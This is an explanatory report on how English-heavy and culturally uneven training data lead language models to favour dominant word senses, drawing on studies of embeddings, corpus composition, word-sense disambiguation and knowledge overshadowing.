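# How imbalanced multilingual training data lead language models to oversimplify culturally specific word meanings

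## What are culturally specific word meanings, and how can a model oversimplify them?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, usually from a very large collection of web pages, books and other sources. These models can work in dozens of languages, but their training text typically contains much more English than any other language, and much more writing from some societies than from others. Many words carry a meaning or feeling specific to one community of speakers. A model may miss it and instead use the word's most frequent meaning, the meaning of its English translation, or a generic definition. An oversimplified reading loses a culturally specific meaning, association or feeling and keeps only a common or generic one.

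Many researchers suspect that the uneven mix of training text causes models to oversimplify culturally specific meanings, and they mainly propose changing that mix through rebalancing or curation. Rebalancing changes how often training draws on each language or source, without adding new text. Curation means selecting, labelling, commissioning or generating text to cover a culture better. Both matter most for low-resource languages, which have little digital text.

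### Senses, associations and missing counterparts

A sense is one of the distinct meanings a word form can have. *Beyond Bilingual* (2017) gives the example of English *interest*, which can mean curiosity about a subject or money paid on savings. French uses *intérêt* for both senses, while Chinese uses two different words. A form with several senses is called polysemous. Linguists often reserve this term for forms whose senses are related, and treat accidental matches separately. This report uses it for both cases, because a model receives only the spelling. Hungarian *hét*, which means both "seven" and "week", is polysemous under either definition.

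Words also have associations for members of a group, including feelings, beyond what they refer to. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) point out in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* that English speakers rate *impressed* as clearly positive, while Italian speakers rate its usual translation, *impressionato*, as rather more negative. Translating one as the other therefore keeps the dictionary meaning but gets the tone slightly wrong.

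Some words have no counterpart in another language. A language spoken far from Norway may lack its own word for a fjord, and speakers usually fill such gaps by borrowing the foreign word. Abstract words cause more trouble. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts Chinese and Spanish concepts by how well they match. Some correspond fully, mostly concrete ones. Others overlap only in part. For example, Chinese *guójiā* can become *nación* or *estado* in Spanish, and the two are not interchangeable. When a concept in one culture has no match in the other, Guo and colleagues call this "cultural vacancy". Their example is *yuan*, roughly the fated affinity that brings people together, which a translator should not simply turn into *destino* ("destiny").

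### The case of "fair"

Even ordinary words may have culturally specific meanings. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2006) argues in *English*, a book about the culture built into that language, that *fair*, as in "that's not fair", has no equivalent in any other language.

Wierzbicka argues that *fair* presupposes people who choose to do something together and accept that certain rules limit what each may do to the others. Someone who calls an act unfair is protesting that it breaks such a rule to someone's disadvantage, and expects other people to agree. Fairness does not require equal treatment, since an only child can call a father "strict but fair" with no sibling for him to treat equally. Wierzbicka says a vendor in a Moroccan market who quotes every buyer a different price is not being unfair either, because buyers and sellers there share no rule about constant prices. *Just*, by contrast,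 suits someone placed above others, such as a king or a judge. Polish divides these meanings differently, so a Pole can call a teacher *sprawiedliwy*, the nearest word to "just", where an English speaker would say "fair".

The strong form of the claim has not held up well. In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman found figurative uses of "fair play" from before 1500, about a century earlier than the examples Wierzbicka relied on. Readers of the post then offered counterexamples from other languages. A Slovenian speaker proposed *pošten* as a near-exact match, but admitted that Slovenian children also shout "To ni fer!" Swedish readers disagreed with each other. One called *rättvis* a one-to-one equivalent, while another explained that the philosopher John Rawls's translator could not use that word for "fairness" in "justice as fairness" because it already meant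 "justice", and so chose a term closer to "reasonableness".

Blog comments are weak evidence, but one good counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every other language. The exchange doesn't refute the weaker claim that two words paired in a dictionary can have different ranges of meaning, and that someone who speaks only one of the languages is unlikely to notice. Liberman's main complaint was about method. He wanted a way to track usage quantitatively across time and place.

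### Measuring the differences

Thompson and colleagues had something similar for place, though not for time. They started from an old idea in linguistics, that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. Software can apply this idea by processing a large body of text and giving each word an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Passages can have embeddings too. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so one can calculate how close two words are and find a given word's neighbours.

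Thompson and colleagues used embeddings built from each language's Wikipedia and a database of words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. For each meaning and each pair of languages, they took up to 100 of the word's closest neighbours in the first language and translated them into the second. They then compared each neighbour's similarity to the original word with its translation's similarity to the counterpart word. The alignment score is the correlation between these two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions. It is 1 if the two neighbourhoods have the same pattern and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

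English *beautiful*, for instance, is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of those three words are much further from *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20, a difference that a bilingual dictionary doesn't show.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "branch" 0.12. These scores are better judged against 0.53 than against 1, because 0.53 was the average when the researchers compared English with English using two different bodies of text. By that standard, "branch" varies more in meaning across languages than "dog", which means much the same thing everywhere.

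These differences were related to culture. Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar customs, as measured by 92 non-linguistic traits recorded by ethnographers. This remained true after controlling for geographic distance and shared linguistic ancestry. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages, leaving most of it unexplained.

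The method gives each word a single embedding, so polysemy lowers the score even where culture plays no part, as with *hét*, though the link with cultural similarity held after controlling for this. Wikipedias also differ in what they cover, but the main findings held up with film subtitles and general web text. A bigger weakness is that the score only modestly tracks what people mean by "the same meaning". Its correlation with human ratings of translation pairs was 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English. Averages over many words are more reliable than the score of any single word.

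Thompson and colleagues found no link between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. A later study, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023), found that concrete meanings such as "hand", "tree" and "pot" varied less, according to Steimer (2023) in *Large-scale data study offers insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*. Lewis et al. argue that literal translation is difficult because, although people agree about what a word refers to, different metaphors and stories connect it to other words.

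Cultures also share many associations with colour words. *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations* surveyed 4,598 people in 30 nations about which emotions they associate with these words. Answers were very similar across nations, with an average similarity of 0.88. Participants tended to link red with love or anger, and black with sadness, fear or hate, The Psychologist reported. Cultural differences are variations on this large set of shared associations, so a model that learned only the shared ones would often sound right.

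### One language, several cultures

Language and culture are not the same thing, though the discussion so far has treated them together because languages are easier to compare. Wierzbicka, for example, ties her account of *fair* to what she calls Anglo English, the English of Britain, the United States, Australia and a few other countries, and treats Singapore English as the expression of a different culture. A training collection can therefore include more English text without including more Singapore English.

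The meaning of red can vary within a single country. On mainland China's stock market, red marks rising prices and green marks falling ones, while Hong Kong uses the reverse. In the experiments reported in *Up or Down?* (2013), mainland participants predicted higher economic growth when the material appeared in red than when it appeared in green, and Hong Kong participants did the opposite. Associations also vary among people in the same region, and Jiang, Zhang and Lu warn against assuming that all or even most Chinese people connect red with gains. Red therefore has no single meaning in Chinese, and a model that confidently gives one is oversimplifying.

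### How a model comes by word meanings

A language model learns what words mean in much the same way as the Wikipedia embeddings did, but on a much larger scale. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large corpus. Each time it predicts badly, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Nobody supplies definitions, so whatever the model has learned about a word by the end of this stage comes from the contexts in which writers used it. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) trace this approach from early models that counted which words occur together to large language models, which capture much finer shades of meaning but still miss some.

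Unlike the older embeddings, a modern model's embeddings depend on context. A token starts with a single list of numbers, whatever its sense, but the model recalculates that list using the tokens around it. *Tie* in "a silk tie" and *tie* in "tie up the horse" can therefore end up with very different embeddings. Since a modern model can distinguish senses in this way, polysemy alone does not explain its failures to do so, and we also have to consider the contexts it learned from.

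The later stages of training, called post-training, teach a model to follow instructions, match people's preferences and reason through problems. They can also change which reading the model offers by default, so a mistake in a finished model does not necessarily come from the pretraining text. Robinson and Lawrence (2025), in *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs*, use the word *fair* to argue that the language in training data shapes the culturally loaded meanings a model learns. Their argument is plausible, but they made it in a position paper and did not measure the effect.

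### Three kinds of oversimplified reading

In Bangla, *maya* is a girl's name and also a word for deep, affectionate compassion. Parents choose the name because of the feeling, so a reader needs to know the custom as well as the grammar to tell which sense is meant. A model that always reads *maya* as the emotion will misread sentences where it is a girl's name. This is dominant-sense bias, the tendency to choose a word's most frequent sense where the context calls for another. *When a Name Is Not a Name* (Shuvo, 2026) gives this example and presents a test built from Bangla words of this type. Both senses are Bengali, so a model can make this mistake without any influence from English.

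In English-sense transfer, a model gives a word in another language a meaning that only its English counterpart has. For example, French *cravate* means a necktie, while English *tie* can also mean a fastening or a drawn match, among other things. A model that treats the two words as equivalent may write a French sentence in which somebody has bound trees together with neckties. The sentence would be grammatical but absurd to a French speaker. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) give this example in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*. They call the phenomenon "language spilling" and use the term for interference from any dominant language, most commonly English.

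In the remaining kind of oversimplification, a model may know that "red" is a colour but miss what the word brings to mind for a particular group. Psychologists study these associations by having people hear or read a cue word and give the first words that occur to them. According to *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), British respondents given "red" tend towards "see red", meaning to lose one's temper, while Australians are more likely to think of "red tape". People in both countries know both phrases but differ in which they think of first. If a model offers only "blue" and "colour", the omission is hard to catch because neither answer is false. A dictionary is enough to catch the neckties error, and a careful reader can tell from the sentence whether Maya is a person, but no dictionary records what "red" brings to mind in Britain or Australia, so researchers have to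 ask people.

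## How unevenly do training data represent languages and cultures?

A model can learn that *Maya* is a name, or that "red" makes Australians think of red tape, only if such uses appear often enough in its training text. Their frequency depends on how much text each language contributes, which of that language's communities the text comes from or describes, and what people were writing about. These are separate imbalances, and correcting one may not correct the others.

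### How much of the text is English?

Meta reported that English made up 89.7% of the pretraining text for Llama 2, its 2023 model, while German, French and Russian made up about 0.2% each. Developers rarely publish such figures. Takase and Honda (2026) point out in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that Alibaba and Google, in their technical reports for the Qwen and Gemma models, explain how they built the training sets but give no detailed statistics about them. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) note in *The Culture Funnel* that the training data of proprietary models remain undocumented. Proprietary models include the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

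Takase and Honda tried to estimate the missing figures from models that anyone can download. They gave each model only the marker for the start of a text, which makes it write more or less at random, and assumed that the languages it wrote in reflected the languages it trained on. They generated 100,000 passages from each model and used identification software to count the passages in each language. For Llama 2, the estimated and published rankings of languages had a correlation of 0.77 or 0.80, depending on the model's size. That is a decent result, but it only checks the order of the languages, so the estimated percentages could still be some way off.

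English made up an estimated 73% to 92% of the training data of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, all released in 2024 or 2025. It made up only 43% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. The web is already uneven, and the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) points out that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have little presence online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Developers then seem to increase the imbalance. Russian made up 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample but only 0.4% to 1.3% of the three models' training data. Chinese made up 4.1% of the sample but 22.8% of the training data of Qwen 3, whose developer is Chinese. Takase and Honda argue that developers have little incentive to add other languages when they want high scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, since those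 scores depend mostly on the total amount of training.

Researchers can measure the mix of languages in open collections directly. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe HPLT 3.0, a collection of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and compare it with three others. English accounts for 55% of HPLT 3.0, 35% of its predecessor HPLT 2.0, 38% of Google's older MADLAD-400, and 78% of FineWeb combined with its multilingual companion, FineWeb2. All four come from web crawls, so much of this variation must come from how the text was collected and cleaned. For instance, HPLT 3.0 removes near-copies of a page across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computing time. An English page that stayed online for years may therefore appear several times.

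Some recent models also have a published training data mix. *Apertus* (2025) presents an open Swiss model trained on data in 1,811 languages. *MrBERT* (2026) and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) present encoders, which are smaller models that turn text into embeddings instead of generating text.

| Collection or model | Year | English share | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 89.7% | developer's figure | Takase and Honda |
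| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 92.3% | estimate | Takase and Honda |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 74.9% | estimate | Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 73.4% | estimate | Takase and Honda |
| FineWeb with FineWeb2 | 2025 | 78% | token count | Oepen and colleagues |
| HPLT 3.0 | 2025 | 55% | token count | Oepen and colleagues |
| Apertus, first stage | 2025 | 56% | token count | *Apertus* |
| MrBERT | 2026 | 67% | token count | *MrBERT* |
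| ModernELECTRA, first stage | 2026 | 47.5% | token count | *ModernELECTRA* |

The mix of languages can change during training, so a single percentage may not describe it fully. Multilingual web text made up about 41% of Apertus's training data in the first stage but about a third in the last two. By contrast, English fell from 47.5% to 29.8% of ModernELECTRA's data over three stages.

The non-English data are also divided unevenly among languages. Apertus spreads the 41% of its data that isn't English over more than 1,800 languages, roughly in proportion to what the web contains. HPLT 3.0 has about 5,000 English tokens for every Basque one. Yiddish makes up 0.05% of the data in ModernELECTRA's first stage, even though the developers raised the share of small languages. Collections that aren't mainly English are uneven too. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a corpus built specifically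 for South African languages that is 65% Afrikaans, 19% English and 0.02% isiNdebele.

The figures for small languages are also the least reliable, because the software that identifies each page's language sometimes mislabels it. When fluent speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, they found that about 70% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and about a quarter of those labeled Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. Token counts also distort comparisons, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

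### Several cultures in one language

Even when a language makes up a large share of training data, the text may cover the countries where it is spoken unevenly. Sahu and colleagues labelled samples from CulturaX, a large multilingual collection of web text, by the country each was about. Among Spanish samples with some cultural content, 32% were about Spain, 13% about Mexico and 13% about Argentina, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. In Arabic, Egypt had the largest share at 19%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 11% and Morocco at 6%.

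Some countries with a small share of the samples are still well represented for their population. Brazil accounts for 74% of the Portuguese-language samples and Portugal for 11%, but Brazil has about twenty times as many people, so Portugal has more samples per person. Germany accounts for 63% of the German-language samples and Austria for 9%, which is roughly what their populations would predict. But a proportionate share does little to help a model learn an Austrian meaning. Where a word means one thing in Vienna and another in Berlin, the model is still trained on about seven texts about Germany for each one about Austria.

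These labels record the place a text is about, which isn't necessarily where its author lives. India ranks second among the English samples, with 8%, ahead of Britain's 4%. Presumably some of the India samples are Indian English and others are by foreigners writing about India. Only the Indian English is much help for learning how Indians use a word.

Country labels also miss some variation within a language. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, argue that when a language makes up only a small share of the data, that share tends to come from its high-prestige varieties, so models get few examples of how people speak in different settings. They did not measure this, but it fits what is known about the kinds of text in these collections.

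### News, shopping and scripture

Oepen and colleagues used software to sort the documents in 104 of their languages by type. Narrative, mainly news reports, was usually the most common type. In the larger European languages, persuasive writing, notably descriptions meant to sell something, was as common or more common. So even when a language has plenty of text, much of it is journalism and product pages, which show only some of the ways people use words.

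Text in smaller languages comes from an even narrower range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In HPLT 3.0, biblical pages alone make up more than half of the data for up to 25 languages, many of them African.

Language identification software may explain part of this pattern. It learns from examples, and for many languages the only clean examples come from the Bible, so it may be better at recognising scripture than a chat between friends. Only 474 of FineWeb2's 1,868 collections contain more than 1,000 documents, so the finding applies to most languages but not to most text. It matters a great deal for those languages, because someone who knew one only from scripture and encyclopedia articles would probably know its words for "covenant" and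 "province" but have little idea how people use it to tease each other.

### Text that comes from somewhere else

Like a Bible translation, much ordinary web text is written in the local language but has stories and settings from elsewhere. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences with their translations across 90 languages, using web crawls from 2017 to 2020. They found 6.4 billion sentences that had at least one translation, and 57.1% of these existed in three or more languages. The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences only, and just 9.4% of all distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation.

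The problem is concentrated in smaller languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in an average of four languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data. Translation quality was also lower for sentences that appeared in more languages, which suggests that machines did most of the mass translation, although the researchers did not trace individual pages to confirm this.

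The researchers also looked at what was being translated. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of English sentences with a translation in just one other language, but 40.1% of those available in eight or more. When they looked up some of these sentences online, most came from filler articles, such as one offering six tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written first in English, probably to earn advertising money. If a language has little other text online, a model may be learning its words from translations of such articles.

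Since then, developers have started translating training text on purpose. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes 1.7 trillion tokens produced by translating educational English web pages into nine languages. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated a sample of English web text into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. Their collection has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish. If a developer pooled the two collections without adjusting them, less than 1% of the Maltese would come from HPLT's naturally occurring text. Maltese would make up a much larger share of the training data, but the names, places and idioms in the added text would still be those of the English originals.

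Idahl and colleagues trained small models to compare the effects of translated and native text. On standard tests in five European languages, a model trained on translated text needed about 72% fewer tokens to match one trained on native text. However, many such tests are themselves translated from English, and the translated training text may have come from better source pages. On tests written by Norwegians, models trained on native Norwegian did better than those trained on translated text throughout training, both at completing idioms and at answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The team trained each model only once, so small gaps would mean little, but the pattern held in both written forms of Norwegian.

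### Measuring cultural content directly

All the counts so far use language or website as a stand-in for culture. Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, tried to measure cultural content directly. They took 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets, most of them used to train models, and had Cohere's Command A model label each sample. A sample counted as cultural if it involved a group's customs, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or merely referred to something culturally specific. For example, adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counted, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

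| Dataset | Purpose | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | following instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | matching preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | following instructions, with prompts from a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | real conversations with AI models | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues call the drop after pretraining a "culture funnel" and describe it as consistent from stage to stage. Their figures don't quite support that, since UltraFeedback has a higher share than Dolci although developers normally use preference data after instruction data. The likely reason is that mathematics, which rarely mentions anything cultural, makes up 42% of Dolci's samples but only 4% of UltraFeedback's. In the humanities and arts, the share does fall at each step, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci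 and 36% in UltraFeedback. OpenThoughts is 89% mathematics, so its share of 0.8% is expected.

Sahu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding languages to a dataset, starting with English and adding one at a time from largest to smallest. The cultural share soon stopped rising, but the number of different places mentioned kept growing. That number can overstate how well the data cover the world, because a country mentioned once counts as much as one mentioned thousands of times. Adding languages only by translating existing content, without adapting it, also adds little cultural variety. The Aya Dataset's high cultural share comes from the people who wrote its prompts.

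These percentages should not be taken too literally. The CulturaX sample contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so English made up only about 12% of it, much less than in any mix in the first table. The 65% therefore describes a mix that no developer would train on, and the true figure for CulturaX could be higher or lower. The sampling may also help explain why India was the most frequent place in CulturaX and why only one South American country made the top 50. India has many languages, each with its own 10,000 documents, while most of South America shares two. But India also led in Dolci, where the sampling was uniform, so the CulturaX sampling can't be the whole explanation.

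The researchers also labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the post-training datasets, which probably exaggerates the drop. A long web page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a local dish than a one-line question is, and a model's answer may contain cultural material that the question lacks. This difference can't explain the whole drop, because the Aya figure also comes from prompts alone and is slightly higher than the figure for CulturaX. Leaving code and tool-use tasks out of Dolci before labelling it probably understates the drop, since the full dataset's cultural share is probably below 12%.

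People also disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three annotators per language labelled 100 prompts, and their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreements were presumably about which kind of culture a prompt involved, which wouldn't affect the overall share. Agreement between Command A and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. All the prompts in this check came from the Aya Dataset, so nobody compared the labels with human judgement on web pages like those in CulturaX. The labels for places were more reliable, with agreement among annotators above 0.7 in every language except Korean.

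Sampling and labelling cannot fully account for a gap as wide as 65% to 0.8%, and a set of mathematics problems would be expected to contain little about cultural topics such as festivals. The gap's effect on models is less clear. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a blog post about the study, suggests that models may lose cultural understanding as training goes on, but according to the paper itself, it remains unknown how much of what a model learned in pretraining is overwritten in later stages.

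The labels also don't track word meanings. The cultural share counts texts that are visibly about a culture, but people mostly use their words while talking about other things. For example, an email complaining that a work rota isn't fair would probably count as having no cultural content, even though models learn what English speakers mean by *fair* from texts like this.

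## Why does a model favour the meaning it has seen most often?

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, but good predictions often depend on which sense of a word the writer meant. After "we moored the boat by the bank", for example, a word about mud is more likely than a word about interest rates. When the context doesn't make the sense clear, the model will be right most often if it favours the sense that is most common in its training text.

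### How prediction rewards a guess about sense

At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 100%, 0.69 nats when *p* is 50%, and 3.91 nats when *p* is 2%. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so if separating two senses of a word leads to better predictions, these adjustments gradually push the model towards separating them.

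A token's starting list of numbers may already favour the word's most common sense. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that the fixed embeddings in older systems were roughly averages of each word's senses, weighted towards the common ones. If the starting lists in a modern model are similar, a word with one dominant sense begins very close to that sense, and only context can move it away. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes this later stage as gradually separating the meaning that fits the context from the word's other meanings.

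Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, describes what an ideal predictor would do:

P(sense given context) ∝ P(context given sense) × P(sense)

P(sense) is how common the sense is in the training text. P(context given sense) is how likely the surrounding words are when a writer uses the word in that sense. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two numbers for each sense and scales the results to add up to 1. A real model doesn't explicitly carry out this calculation, but the closer it gets to the lowest possible loss, the more closely its predictions should match the results.

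### An invented example

Suppose a language has a word, *dorva*, that means "bridge" in 98% of its occurrences and, in the other 2%, a loaf that two families share to end a quarrel. The word and the figures are invented for illustration.

With no helpful context, an ideal predictor gives "bridge" a probability of 98% and "loaf" 2%. For it to prefer "loaf", the context must be more than 49 times as likely with the loaf sense as with the bridge sense, because 98 divided by 2 is 49. If a sentence mentions two families, which is 20 times as common around the loaf sense, that is strong evidence, but "bridge" is still more likely, at 71%. If the sentence also mentions an oven, which is independently five times as common around the loaf sense, the combined evidence is 100 to 1 and "loaf" becomes more likely, at 67%.

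Answering "bridge" in the first case is reasonable, because for text like the training text it's right more often than not. But the person using the model may write differently. If people in one valley mostly use *dorva* for the loaf, while most of the language's web pages come from the capital, a guess that suits the capital will usually be wrong in the valley. An Austrian meaning is in a similar position in a collection with seven texts about Germany for every one about Austria.

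The 98% also limits how much a model gains from learning the difference. Compare a predictor that knows only how common the two senses are with one that always knows which is meant. In one occurrence out of 50, knowing that the word means "loaf" can save up to 3.91 nats. In the other 49, knowing that it means "bridge" can save only about 0.02. The average is

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.098 nats per occurrence.

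If the two senses were equally common, the limit would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, about seven times as high. Both figures are upper limits because many of the words that follow *dorva* would be equally likely after either sense.

For a rare word, learning to tell the senses apart reduces the total loss even less. If *dorva* occurs a million times in the corpus, knowing which sense is meant each time can reduce the total loss by up to 98,000 nats. If it occurs a thousand times, the reduction is at most 98 nats. In a language with little text, nearly every word is rare by the standards of English, so training puts less pressure on a model to learn a word's less common senses. Sampling the language ten times as often would make the possible reduction ten times as large, but the ratio between the senses would still be 49 to 1, because "bridge" and "loaf" would both appear ten times as often. Rarity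 can't be the whole explanation, since models also misread some very common Arabic words.

### What models do without enough context

"Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there or that Alex is probably there. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested how well models separate such readings of *must* and *may*. Earlier studies of general English found that 84% of uses of *must* express obligation and 83% of uses of *may* express possibility rather than permission. For each reading, the researchers averaged the embeddings that a model produced for labelled examples, then checked which average each new example was closer to. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

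The first test used single sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles. GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 99% when *must* expressed obligation and 8% when it meant "probably". Pythia, a larger model from 2023, scored 98% and 19% on the same two meanings. Both models scored 99% on *may* for possibility but only 26% or 27% on *may* for permission. When a preceding sentence made the meaning clear, both scored at least 90% on every meaning.

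Those clearer sentences came from a different dataset and may have been easier in other ways. Recordings of mothers playing with small children allowed a better comparison, because the researchers could test the same sentences with and without the few remarks before them. Adding those remarks raised GPT-2's score on *must* meaning "probably" from 26% to 75%. This fits Bayes' rule, in which frequency matters most when context provides little information. But GPT-2 also did badly in these recordings on *may* for possibility, which doesn't fit because that is the more common sense in general English, though there were only 16 examples of it.

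The very low scores probably exaggerate the problem. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so their embedding of *must* can't reflect the words "be at school" that come after it. RoBERTa, a model of similar age that uses the words on both sides, scored 87% on *must* meaning "probably" in the single sentences. A left-to-right model whose embedding of *must* is closer to the wrong meaning may well represent the right one by the end of the sentence. Başar and colleagues also had to assume that the senses of the two verbs appear in the models' training text in roughly the same proportions as in general English, because nobody has labelled the senses in that text.

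In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) invented ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated words in collections of recipes and children's stories. In the recipes, they replaced half the occurrences of both *marmalade* and *structure* with *structalade*. They trained small models from scratch on the altered texts, then gave them neutral sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one." The models' internal numbers for these sentences tended to be closer to those for the same sentence with the more frequent original word. When the sentence mentioned one of the original words, the numbers moved towards that word's meaning, mainly in the middle stages of the calculation.

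Since *structalade* has no history outside these recipes, the lean must come from the training text or from the spelling, which shares pieces with both words. Regneri and colleagues did not vary the ratio of the two senses for a given word, so their experiment can't show how quickly the lean grows. They also measured the lean inside the models, not in the text the models wrote.

Much stronger models rarely choose the wrong sense in English when given a list of options. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave 57 models words in context along with their dictionary senses, and the best model chose correctly 95.6% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes, because three professional lexicographers who reviewed the hardest items agreed only moderately with each other. Dominant-sense bias is therefore not an unavoidable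 result of predicting text. But these models were trained on vast amounts of English, and the lists included rare senses that a model might otherwise have missed.

### When frequent knowledge overshadows rare knowledge

An ideal predictor should handle a rare case correctly if the context fully identifies it. The phrase "Happy New" is far more common than "Happy Groundhog", but the predictor should still choose "Day" after "Groundhog", however large the imbalance.

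Real models don't always manage this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements. Each frequent statement had a rare partner that shared most of its tokens but differed in a distinguishing part and in the correct ending. The frequent statements outnumbered the rare ones by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The researchers counted how often a model gave the frequent ending to a rare statement, and divided this by how often it gave the frequent ending where it belonged. The resulting error rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio P:

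R = α log(P / P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much error as raising it from 20:1 to 100:1. All the training statements were true, so the models were not repeating mistakes from their data.

Zhang and colleagues call this overshadowing. They describe the model as treating "Happy Groundhog" as if it contained only the shared part, "Happy", and giving the ending that usually follows. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model gives the context too little weight. A model can therefore favour a frequent meaning either because the context is ambiguous or because the model gives too little weight to a clue that a person would find decisive.

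Models also missed the clue more easily when it made up a smaller part of the sentence. Schrödinger's thought experiment starts with a live cat. When a short question put a dead cat in the box instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive. When a longer question described the dead cat in wording closer to the original experiment, GPT-4o answered 50%. When the researchers asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as if the word *African* were not there. These are single examples, but the last one resembles a cultural oversimplification quite closely.

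The rare knowledge may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then boosted the predictions those words made more likely. Without further training, this raised the share of correct answers on their own test from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B, released in 2023.

Larger models made more of these errors, both in this study and in the earlier *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), which further trained existing models on imbalanced data. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the statements were highly repetitive. Today's largest models are therefore not necessarily the worst at rare senses, and the English results from Philippov and colleagues suggest that they aren't.

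### When a meaning is too rare to learn

A model can neglect a clue only if it has learned what the clue means. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how large a share of the training text a set of facts must make up for a model to learn it. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies at shares up to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. More training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the model still recalled almost none of the biographies after each had appeared about 3,000 times.

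Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a bag of limited size. A model can store only so much, so it reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes up. Below some frequency, storing a fact reduces the loss too little to justify the space, however long training goes on. The same reasoning applies in the *dorva* example, where learning the rare sense would reduce the loss only slightly, and only rarely.

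If this is right, removing some of the biographies should improve recall, because the model would train on each remaining one more often. In a larger version of the experiment, keeping only half the biographies raised the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters from almost zero to 37%.

The threshold also falls as models get larger. Gu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects correctly. This can be consistent with the overshadowing results, since a larger model may store more rare facts and still confuse some of them with similar frequent ones.

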